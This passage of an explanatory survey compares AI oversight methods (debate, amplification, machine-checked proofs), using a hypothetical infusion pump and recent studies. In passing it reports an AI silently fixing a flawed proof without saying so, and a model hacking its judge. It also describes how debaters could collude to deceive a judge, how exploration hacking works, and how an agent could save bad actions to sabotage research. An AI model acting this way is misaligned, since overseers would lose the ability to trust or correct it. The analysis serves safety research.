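| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
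| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The last two columns are close in nearly every row, so rebuttals added little or nothing. An overseer who only needs a verdict could save money by asking for a single critique. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which these experiments did not test.

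The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. In mathematics, the author's defence made every judge less accurate, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from reversing that loss. The gpt-oss pair counts as a gain in mathematics because debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the judge did just as well (0.750) when it read only the solution.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, since a judge that guesses can raise its score by saying yes and no more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures, which show smaller but still significant gains of about 11 points on logic and 8 on code for the three original pairs. The commenter also thought the method was more like an elaborate grader than an adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree, and the researchers accept that it isn't adversarial.

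Their update also casts some doubt on how much the judges check. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. If so, the overseer was trusting a copy of the model that wrote the solution.

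### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the minds of people who start out wrong. They asked 507 people about scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The participant chose between two statements about US policy on such aircraft in the 1970s, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

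Before the debate, 41.3% of participants chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Afterwards, it was about nine points ahead of the consultant group, but only about eight points above the 50% expected from guessing.

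Confidence helped identify the better judgments. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61.3% were right after reading it. A little over a quarter of the sample were at least 85% confident, and 75% of them were right. When the researchers combined people's answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate had no measurable benefit.

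AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The stronger judges probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to start from a false belief. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given this instruction, 3.5% chose the true statement before the debate and 20.2% did afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instruction also told the models to answer from the perspective they had been given, so some may have kept giving the false answer because they were told to.

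Using more AI judges did not reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

These results don't contradict the gains that Kenton and colleagues found with an AI judge. Their judge could work through the mathematics and check a critique, while a judge reading two conflicting claims about aviation policy can check very little. The main benefit they found also came from keeping the judge reliable over a long training run, which a test on finished debates can't measure.

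### Letting the AI systems agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the AI systems should compete at all. They used expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers and at least one was right. In their method, the models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model judging the outcome was right 62.1% of the time. After a standard debate, in which neither side could give way, it was right 49.2% of the time, no better than choosing between the two answers by tossing a coin.

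The method is suitable for models that make honest mistakes, but not for an AI that might be lying, because it assumes that both models follow their instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues say that neither this method nor debate is safe against a fundamentally dishonest model. The judge usually accepts an answer that both models agree on, so two models could mislead it by agreeing on a falsehood.

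### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the Elo ratings from chess to estimate how oversight changes as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. Language models of different strengths played four games in which an overseer tries to stop a deceiver. Depending on the game, the overseer judges a debate, looks for a liar in the party game Mafia, inspects code for a hidden fault, or tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

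They then considered a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on until the chain spans 400 points of general ability. Oversight has to succeed at every link, so a chain of two links that each succeed 72% of the time succeeds about 52% of the time. With the best number of links for each game, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code and 9.4% for the simulated escape. All four estimates are lower when the final system is stronger.

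Debate performed best because more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Its lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer has no such easy way to win the other games. The trend also comes from existing models and from debates in which the two sides really opposed each other. Engels and colleagues note that more advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

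No experiment has yet tested debaters that are far more capable than their judge. The widest gap between debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested was on logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. But the judge could still test a proposed rule against the puzzle's examples. If an AI defended a new drug with an argument that no available judge could follow or test, the judge would have to decide which debater sounded more convincing. These experiments give little reason to expect that to work.

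## Judgment tasks and the source of ground truth

Kenton and colleagues could see their model hacking the judge because they already had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. Nobody has a list of correct answers for the pump's alarm messages. An overseer can only check an AI's claim about the messages against something people have said or written, and the methods differ in which statements they use for this check.

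### Where each method stops checking

A machine-checked proof goes no deeper than its specification and, for a physical device such as the pump, its world model.

Debate ultimately relies on the judge's verdict on the last sub-claim. UK AISI's sketch of a safety case for debate describes the standard behind that verdict as an imaginary computation called M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human judge, or a model that simulates one, about every path through them. M would take too much computation to run, so debate tries to reach its answer by following a single path. To trust the result, an overseer has to believe that real debaters reach nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. The theorems about debate support only the first belief. They don't show, for example, how a nurse's opinion of a message relates to what happens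 on a ward at night.

M can go wrong even if the judge at the end of every path is right, because a word can change its meaning between sub-claims, as it can between sub-questions in amplification. Suppose Alice argues that a message is clear, and that clear messages prevent mistakes. If one judge takes "clear" to mean legible from across the room, and the other that the nurse knows what to do next, both can be right, but it doesn't follow that the message prevents mistakes. UK AISI notes that cross-examination has a defence against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

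Amplification rests on people's answers to the smallest sub-questions and on how a person combines them.

| Method | What it treats as true | When people judge | Who picks the questions they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The specification and the world model | Before the AI starts work | The people who write and audit the specification |
| Debate | The judge's verdict on the last sub-claim | During each debate | The debaters |
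| Amplification | Answers to the smallest sub-questions, and the way a person combines them | While the model trains | The person who splits the question, and later a model that imitates that person |
| One AI with spot-checks | People's answers to a sample of questions | After the AI has committed to its answers | Chance |

Formal methods therefore also depend on human judgment, but people exercise it in advance. The engineers could handle part of requirement B this way. A panel of nurses could try fifty alarm messages in simulated emergencies and match each one to a fault. The engineers could then specify that the pump must show only those messages, each for its matching fault, and the AI would have to prove that its program meets this requirement.

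The panel would finish before the AI had written anything, so the AI could neither argue with the nurses nor choose what they saw. Outsiders could also inspect the list. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a major benefit of formal specifications, because regulators and the public can challenge them. However, the pump would have no message for a fault that nobody foresaw. In a debate, a judge can consider a message that nobody had thought of before, but the AI systems then influence what the judge hears.

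### The gap between words and formulas

To fix a judgment in advance, someone has to translate it into a formula, and the formula may not mean what the words meant. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of translation into Lean. In the first, people already have a correct formal statement of a theorem, and an AI turns a written argument for it into a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments. An AI that succeeds at the first, easier task has shown that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument for it was right.

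They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. An AI that keeps revising its work until Lean accepts it has a strong incentive to repair a bad argument.

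A similar problem arose with a much more important result. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a solution to the equations of fluid flow in which the fluid starts from rest and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared two intermediate steps in the paper with the closest steps in OpenAI's Lean code. To control m derivatives of a certain solution, the paper's Lemma 8.6 needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs m + 5 and so proves something weaker. The Lean version of the other step, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, has an extra quantity and is proved differently. The Lean code therefore doesn't confirm either step as the paper states it.

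Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their complaint matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or reuse Lemma 8.6. But an overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can reasonably reply that only the Lean statement has to match the theorem, because Lean has checked a complete proof of that statement, whether or not a matching proof exists in English.

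A translation can get the statement wrong too. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who examined one of the books. Meta had reported translating 56% of its target statements, but he could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

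Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. Their proof uses a polynomial equation that involves a number n and at least nine unknowns. N is the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and r = 1/(N + 1). A textbook then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is true of every number, but r exists only if there is such an n. No algorithm can always tell whether there is, even with an oracle for the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, they make the question harder than any fixed level in a standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

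Lean doesn't catch the mistake. If the equation is x + y − n = 0, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The same function could cause an error in a specification for the pump. Suppose the engineers want the alarm to sound within ten seconds of a blockage. They write that the smallest whole number of seconds after which it sounds is at most ten. If the alarm never sounds, the set of such times is empty, so the function returns 0 and the pump meets the specification.

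The hardness result is less of a threat to the engineers, because it concerns a translator that must judge every possible text, while they have one short specification and can reject anything doubtful. They could require a proof that each thing they define exists, in this case that the alarm sounds at some point. This rule would reject some sound definitions because nobody can find the proof, but it would also reject the silent pump.

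### Requirements that resist a formula

A careful reader can repair the alarm rule, but it is much less clear that anyone could write a formula for "do no harm" or "do what the user intended". Dalrymple and colleagues set out much of the critics' case themselves. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to read the beliefs of a system that nobody can interpret. People also disagree about what counts as harm, such as whether an accurate but frightening prognosis harms the patient who receives it.

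Measurable substitutes tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The number of incident reports from a ward might be a fair measure of harm today, but an AI rewarded for lowering it could make the report form harder to find. Learning the specification from people's behaviour is also difficult, because even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit many different accounts of what people want, and the learned account is usually too opaque to audit.

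Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies.

- **Conservative rules** are stricter than safety requires. The engineers don't have to define every clear message if they can list fifty that are clear enough.
- **Several specifications at once** make it harder to exploit a gap in any one of them. If three teams each have a 10% chance of overlooking a given flaw, and they err independently, all three overlook it one time in a thousand. But if none of them has ever thought about battery changes, three specifications are no better than one.
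- **Narrow tasks** may need no definition of harm. Examples are a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.
- **Rules for the whole system** can be easier to write than rules for its parts. Nobody has a formula for whether a picture contains a pedestrian, but engineers can state formally that a car must not hit anything.

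They add that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This argument is less persuasive when applied to debate, because a judge can apply the word "harm" without defining it.

The replies work best where people can accept rules that are stricter than necessary. A pump limited to fifty messages, for example, is still useful. But for the memo about merging two maternity wards, it is hard to think of a conservative rule that would exclude bad recommendations and still allow a useful one.

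### What a biased judge rewards

A judge's random mistakes should largely cancel out over many debates, but debaters learn from systematic ones. For example, nurses reading messages at a desk might prefer long, complete ones, even though they do better with short ones in an emergency. A debater who honestly argued for the short message would keep losing. Because training rewards winning, both debaters would learn to argue for the long message, and more training would only make them better at predicting what a nurse at a desk will say.

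A dishonest debater can also steer the argument towards sub-claims that the judge gets wrong, which Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, describes as the judge's cognitive blind spots. If a judge is wrong about 1% of a million possible sub-claims, a random spot-check has only a 1% chance of hitting one of those errors, but the debater has 10,000 of them to choose from.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had people judge debates in which one side's case exploited a bias, such as the tendency to trust longer arguments. Knowing about the bias didn't seem to help. Judges whose comments alluded to it sided with the biased debater in 8 of 13 cases, a similar rate to the 104 of 162 for judges who noticed nothing wrong. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate did better, choosing the biased debater in 2 of 8 cases, compared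 with 119 of 188 for everyone else. Eight cases are too few to rely on, but the result suggests training judges to look for inconsistencies instead of warning them about biases.

A model would usually replace the human judge, because training needs so many verdicts. UK AISI therefore asks for separate evidence that people's verdicts are close enough to the truth and that the model's verdicts are close enough to people's. Developers can measure human mistakes in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though people may make different mistakes in other subjects. The model might also deliberately misreport how people would judge, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

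### Juries, confidence and blocked questions

Voudouris proposes debate by jury as a partial remedy. Like a vote among copies of a model, a jury helps when its members make different mistakes, but a bias that most of them share can make the majority less accurate than a single juror.

Juries of AI judges gain little over a single judge because the jurors make similar mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that jurors' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test when the jurors were copies of the same Qwen3 model, and about 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the usual formula for correlated samples, nine jurors are equivalent to about 1.05 independent jurors at a correlation of 0.95, and to about 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7. Mixing different models does not guarantee a larger gain. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three different models was right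 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Discussion among similar judges can even make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues studied AI judges that were outnumbered on their panels. In panels of copies of one model, judges that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges that started with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models.

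Another possible remedy is to give more weight to confident verdicts. UK AISI lists this as an open question for training, and it helped the human groups that Carro and colleagues studied. It works only if judges are less confident when they are wrong, but the nurse at the desk may be quite certain that the long message is clearer.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, suggests in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that a protocol could tolerate human errors even if no one knows which answers are wrong. The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some set of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace people's answers to any fraction ε of the questions with answers of his choice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she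 has an argument that survives every possible set of replacements.

For example, Alice says that nurses prefer the new alarm messages, and 540 of 1,000 comparisons favour them. With ε at 1%, Bob can reverse ten answers, which leaves 530 in favour, so Alice wins. With ε at 4%, he can reverse forty, which leaves 500, so she no longer has a majority.

The result depends heavily on which set of questions the 1% refers to. Suppose it refers to 100,000 questions of the kind nurses face at work, including the 1,000 comparisons. Bob can then replace all 1,000 answers, so Alice loses even if she is right. A commenter on the post raises this objection with a different example. The 1% could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters ask, which anyone can read in the transcripts. But debaters may have drifted towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong, which would make the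 assumption false.

Bob also has to decide in advance which answers he would reject, but a full list would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking a freshly restored Cliff about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample shows whether he rejects too many answers. But Cliff must work out his whole strategy before the debate begins.

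Nobody can measure ε directly on questions with no known answers. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to give a sample of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time, and treat their answers as more accurate. Another is to raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. The second method chooses ε to keep the protocol useful, so the actual error rate may be higher than ε.

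UK AISI also proposes letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, and its safety case excludes value judgments. These restrictions are reasonable for an AI that designs machine learning experiments, but a hospital that has to weigh money against travel time for women in labour would get no answer to its most important question, because that question calls for a value judgment.

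### Judging conceptual research on alignment

AI safety research is itself a hard case, because developers hope to hand much of it to AI. Some of it produces measurable results, but other parts are closer to philosophy, such as deciding whether a proposed definition of deception covers every case that matters. Formal proof can't settle such questions, and a mistake could become visible in practice too late to correct. *Can we safely automate alignment research* observes that human reflection is a comparatively weak way to evaluate this kind of work. It suggests starting with empirical research, where evaluation is easier, and using the results to improve methods such as scalable oversight before relying on them for conceptual work.

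Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They call many alignment research tasks fuzzy, meaning that the tasks lack clear success criteria and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. They expect AI systems to do worse than people on these tasks, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may look nothing like human ones, and some arguments may be impossible for any human reviewer to evaluate. AI systems that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes.

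The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that an AI is safe, and each result is three times as likely if the AI is safe as if it isn't. A reader who starts at 50% and treats the experiments as independent should end up 99.998% sure that the AI is safe. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, so that one result determines the others, they count as a single experiment and the reader should be only 75% sure. A judge who examines one experiment at a time could assess all ten correctly and still miss that they rely on the same test.

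UK AISI adds that a good researcher's sense of which ideas are promising may be an intuition that an honest debater can't break into steps for a judge.

### One mistake or an acceptable rate of mistakes

If the specification and the world model are right, the engineers can rely on the proof about the dose limit and install the program in ten thousand pumps without asking how often it fails. Debate can't provide such a guarantee, so UK AISI builds its safety case around a setting where a few failures are acceptable.

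In this setting, an AI agent does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The case depends on four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
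3. The fraction stays small after training, because the company keeps judging the agent's work by debate and retraining it.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The fourth claim assumes that every mistake is as harmful as it could be. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and it would need five bad actions to sabotage the research. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in 270 contains five or more. But a deceptive agent might save them up, taking five in every fifth run and none in the others, which also averages one per run. So besides a low error rate, the company needs a setting in which sabotage takes many more bad actions than the agent can fit into a run.

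The first claim has a gap because nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it might never raise an objection that it doesn't want people to learn about. UK AISI hopes that someone will find a way to show that a model is not exploration hacking, but concludes that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

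In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail, because retraining after a fatal mistake comes too late. One idea is to debate each action before the agent takes it. A debate with a low average error rate would still be a poor reason to install dose software, because a single bad program could harm patients on every ward that uses it. The alarm messages are lower-stakes if the hospital introduces them carefully, by trying them on one ward with staff who know the old messages standing by, and withdrawing any that cause confusion.

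### Dividing the pump between proof and debate

The engineers can therefore demand a proof for requirement A and hold a debate about requirement B, which follows the division proposed in the work on prover-estimator debate. Even work that can be checked automatically often needs debate too. Kenton and colleagues point out that a coding agent should write code that people can maintain and that passes its tests.

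Debate can also help decide whether the engineers stated requirement A correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree. Suppose the dose limit is 10 milligrams an hour, and one draft applies it to each hour on the clock while another applies it to any period of sixty minutes. An AI could point to a pump that delivers 10 milligrams at 2:50 and another 10 at 3:05. Only the first draft allows this, so the engineers will know at once which they meant.

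In a full debate, Alice would defend the specification and Bob would look for a pump that satisfies it but the engineers would refuse to install, such as the one with the silent alarm. A computer can confirm that Bob's pump satisfies the specification, so the engineers only have to decide whether they would accept the pump. If they reject it, that one pump refutes Alice's defense, however long her argument is.

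The engineers learn less if Bob finds nothing, because he may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about one, and two copies of the same model may well overlook the same thing. The engineers can at least ask him to attack the world model too. If he objects that changing the battery erases the log of past doses, they can change a battery and check whether the log is still there, instead of deciding which debater sounds more convincing.

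## How much human work each method needs

The engineers write the pump's dose limit once and can check every later version of the software against it, but someone has to judge the alarm messages again whenever they change. If writing and auditing a specification takes 200 hours, and settling the same question by debate would take a person two hours per program, the specification saves work once the AI has submitted more than 100 programs.

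Mathematicians benefit less from this because nearly every theorem has its own statement, so they need a new audit for each result. Some audits are far bigger than others.

### What people have to read before they accept a proof

The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the files contain the whole claim. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had a statement of the hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities say experts had carefully vetted, so the hardest human work was finished before the proof existed. The machine checks were quick, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the evening of the release that one independent kernel had accepted the proof in under 28 minutes.

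Five days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorem statements did not change, so nobody had to audit them again. A computer took five hours to run the shorter proof through six kernels.

An audit takes much longer when the library lacks the necessary definitions. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, in November 2026 a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the key definitions. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, those definitions would take 56 hours and the statement of the Hodge conjecture at least 100. Reading 17 million lines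 at the same speed would take 85 working years.

But the number of lines is a poor guide to how long an audit takes. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, of ten results with Lean proofs. The proofs were 379 times as large as the statements, but the statements used 218 custom definitions, even where Mathlib had its own. The statement of one result, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, has only 223 lines, yet Kallel and El Louadi estimate that checking it would take days and require a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean fluently. The project's records listed the statements as reviewed by AI agents. Four weeks after the release, people were still arguing about whether the counterexample was valid.

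Part of that argument looks unnecessary. A critic said the groups in the proof lack a property the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, and the specialist only needs to read the other definitions.

Even careful people miss things in an audit. Kallel and El Louadi describe a slip in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The theorem limits the density inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r. The constant c was meant to be the same for all packings, but the formal statement allowed a different c for each one. They point out that people who used to read a proof line by line would also notice whether its statement made sense. Now somebody has to check that deliberately, and Kallel and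 El Louadi recommend giving the job to a named person with time set aside for it.

### From seL4 to xv6

Until recently, writing the proof took far more work than writing the specification. In 2009 a team finished verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts the proof at roughly 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on tools and libraries. Writing the top-level specification took about four person-months, and designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

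In 2026 two researchers at MIT verified xv6, a teaching kernel, in 102 days. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs about the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter, and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions. If both worked on it every day, the project took less than seven person-months, or about a twentieth of the effort specific to seL4.

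The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once and models the hardware in more detail than the seL4 proof does. But it doesn't show that the kernel ever responds, whereas the seL4 team proved that every call to their kernel finishes. The xv6 project also needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, and in their longer prompts they told the agents which abstractions to use.

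Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read the proofs, but anyone who relies on their main theorem has to trust its statement. The statement uses about 4,600 lines of their own definitions, plus a processor model of more than 21,000 lines. Nearly two thirds of their own lines describe memory, the disk and other hardware, and reading alone can't show whether these descriptions are right. The researchers ran 77 tests on their model and on real or emulated machines, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes didn't. They corrected the model and then had to revise the proof.

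Writing specifications also exposed a bug that broke none of the kernel's internal rules. The command kill(0) marked an unused slot in the list of running programs, so the next program to use that slot would be killed immediately. This behavior was clearly unwanted, but nobody noticed it until someone wrote down what the command did.

Each change to a program can invalidate its proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6. The median update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agents' time, and the slowest took 12 hours. The seL4 team once spent about a person-year re-verifying a change that affected less than 5% of the code. That change altered the kernel's basic design, so it was harder than most of the xv6 updates, but the drop in effort is still large.

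AI can write specifications too. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that writes formal models of software and automatically searches them for errors. Across 48 programs, it took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57, while experts need months to write such specifications by hand. But if the AI is untrusted, people still have to audit the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software written by AI agents, calls a specification that doesn't match its published standard the largest remaining risk. One such mismatch caused a defect in the project's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications, which would let every developer share one audit.

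In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. The xv6 project came close to this, though the researchers also did much of the design.

### A million gates and 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in a debate by the number of bits the judge reads. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays perfectly.

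They represent the problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Suppose the pump's alarm should sound if the line is blocked and the pump is running, or if the battery is low and the pump is unplugged. This takes two AND gates and an OR gate. Suppose also that the line is blocked, the pump is running and unplugged, and the battery is full. The first AND gate should then output 1, the second 0 and the OR gate 1, so the alarm should sound. Alice claims that it should stay silent.

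1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. He can also point to the final gate if Alice has given it the value 1, since that contradicts her claim.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs.

If Alice writes 0 for the first gate, Bob points to it, and the judge sees an AND gate with two inputs of 1 and an output of 0. If she writes 1 there and 0 for the final gate, Bob points to the final gate, and the judge sees an OR gate with a 1 among its inputs and an output of 0. This works for any circuit, because the final value can be false only if at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs.

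In a circuit with s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to say which gate Bob chose, and the judge reads three more bits to check it. The debate query complexity is therefore at most

log₂ s + 3.

For 1,048,576 gates, or 2²⁰, this is 23 bits, although Alice has written more than a million.

The judge can't read much less than this and still reliably get the right answer. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2ᵏ possible places to look. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

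Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to everything that debate can efficiently decide. The judge may need a long computation to pick the winner, so Alice writes out that computation as well, and Bob points to one bad step. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 bits are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This claim is too strong, because the bound also depends on the size of the judge's computation. If the input has n = 2²⁰ bits and the judge's computation needs n³ gates, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very small.

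The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the wrong gate. It also assumes that every bit has an exact value, which the judge reads without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters are limited or when the judge has to ask about human values. Earlier protocols suggest that relaxing these assumptions takes a lot of human work. The sensitivity-based protocol, in which Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, needed 293 debates in the earlier example. Doubly-efficient debate, which allows people's answers to vary, could need millions of answers to one question.

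The number of bits in this model also doesn't measure how much expert time is needed. Of the 23 bits, 20 only tell the judge where to look, which takes a moment. But one of the other three might be the answer to "Would a tired nurse understand this message?", and a panel could spend a day in a simulated ward answering it. The judge may also need a lot of background to understand a single step. For example, a lawyer judging one clause of a contract first has to find out how the contract defines its terms.

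### People at every leaf, or a model in their place

The earlier amplification tree has 1,000 leaf questions and 111 questions above them. If a person spends five minutes answering each leaf question, and ten minutes splitting each higher question and combining the answers, one final answer takes about 102 hours of human work.

If a model is trained to do this work, people don't have to repeat it for every question, but they first have to demonstrate how to split questions. Each of Christiano and colleagues' puzzles needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrated splits. At ten minutes each, those would take a person 1,000 to 4,000 hours, about as long as it would take people to answer 10 to 40 questions with the full tree. After that, each new answer would take almost no human time. Real tasks could need far more demonstrations than puzzles do.

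People also have to check that the model still answers as they would. As with the spot-checks on a single AI, if they make about 300 random comparisons and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the model differs from them on less than 1% of sub-questions. They have to repeat this whenever the model or the kind of question changes. An AI judge in a debate needs the same checks.

### Proofs that nobody reads

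Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, criticised, simplified and reused its proof. Long mechanical proofs that nobody reads can't earn trust this way. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. They write that AI has made arguments almost effortless to produce, but human attention is as limited as before. A specialist who needed two weeks to referee each paper would take about 28 years to referee them all.

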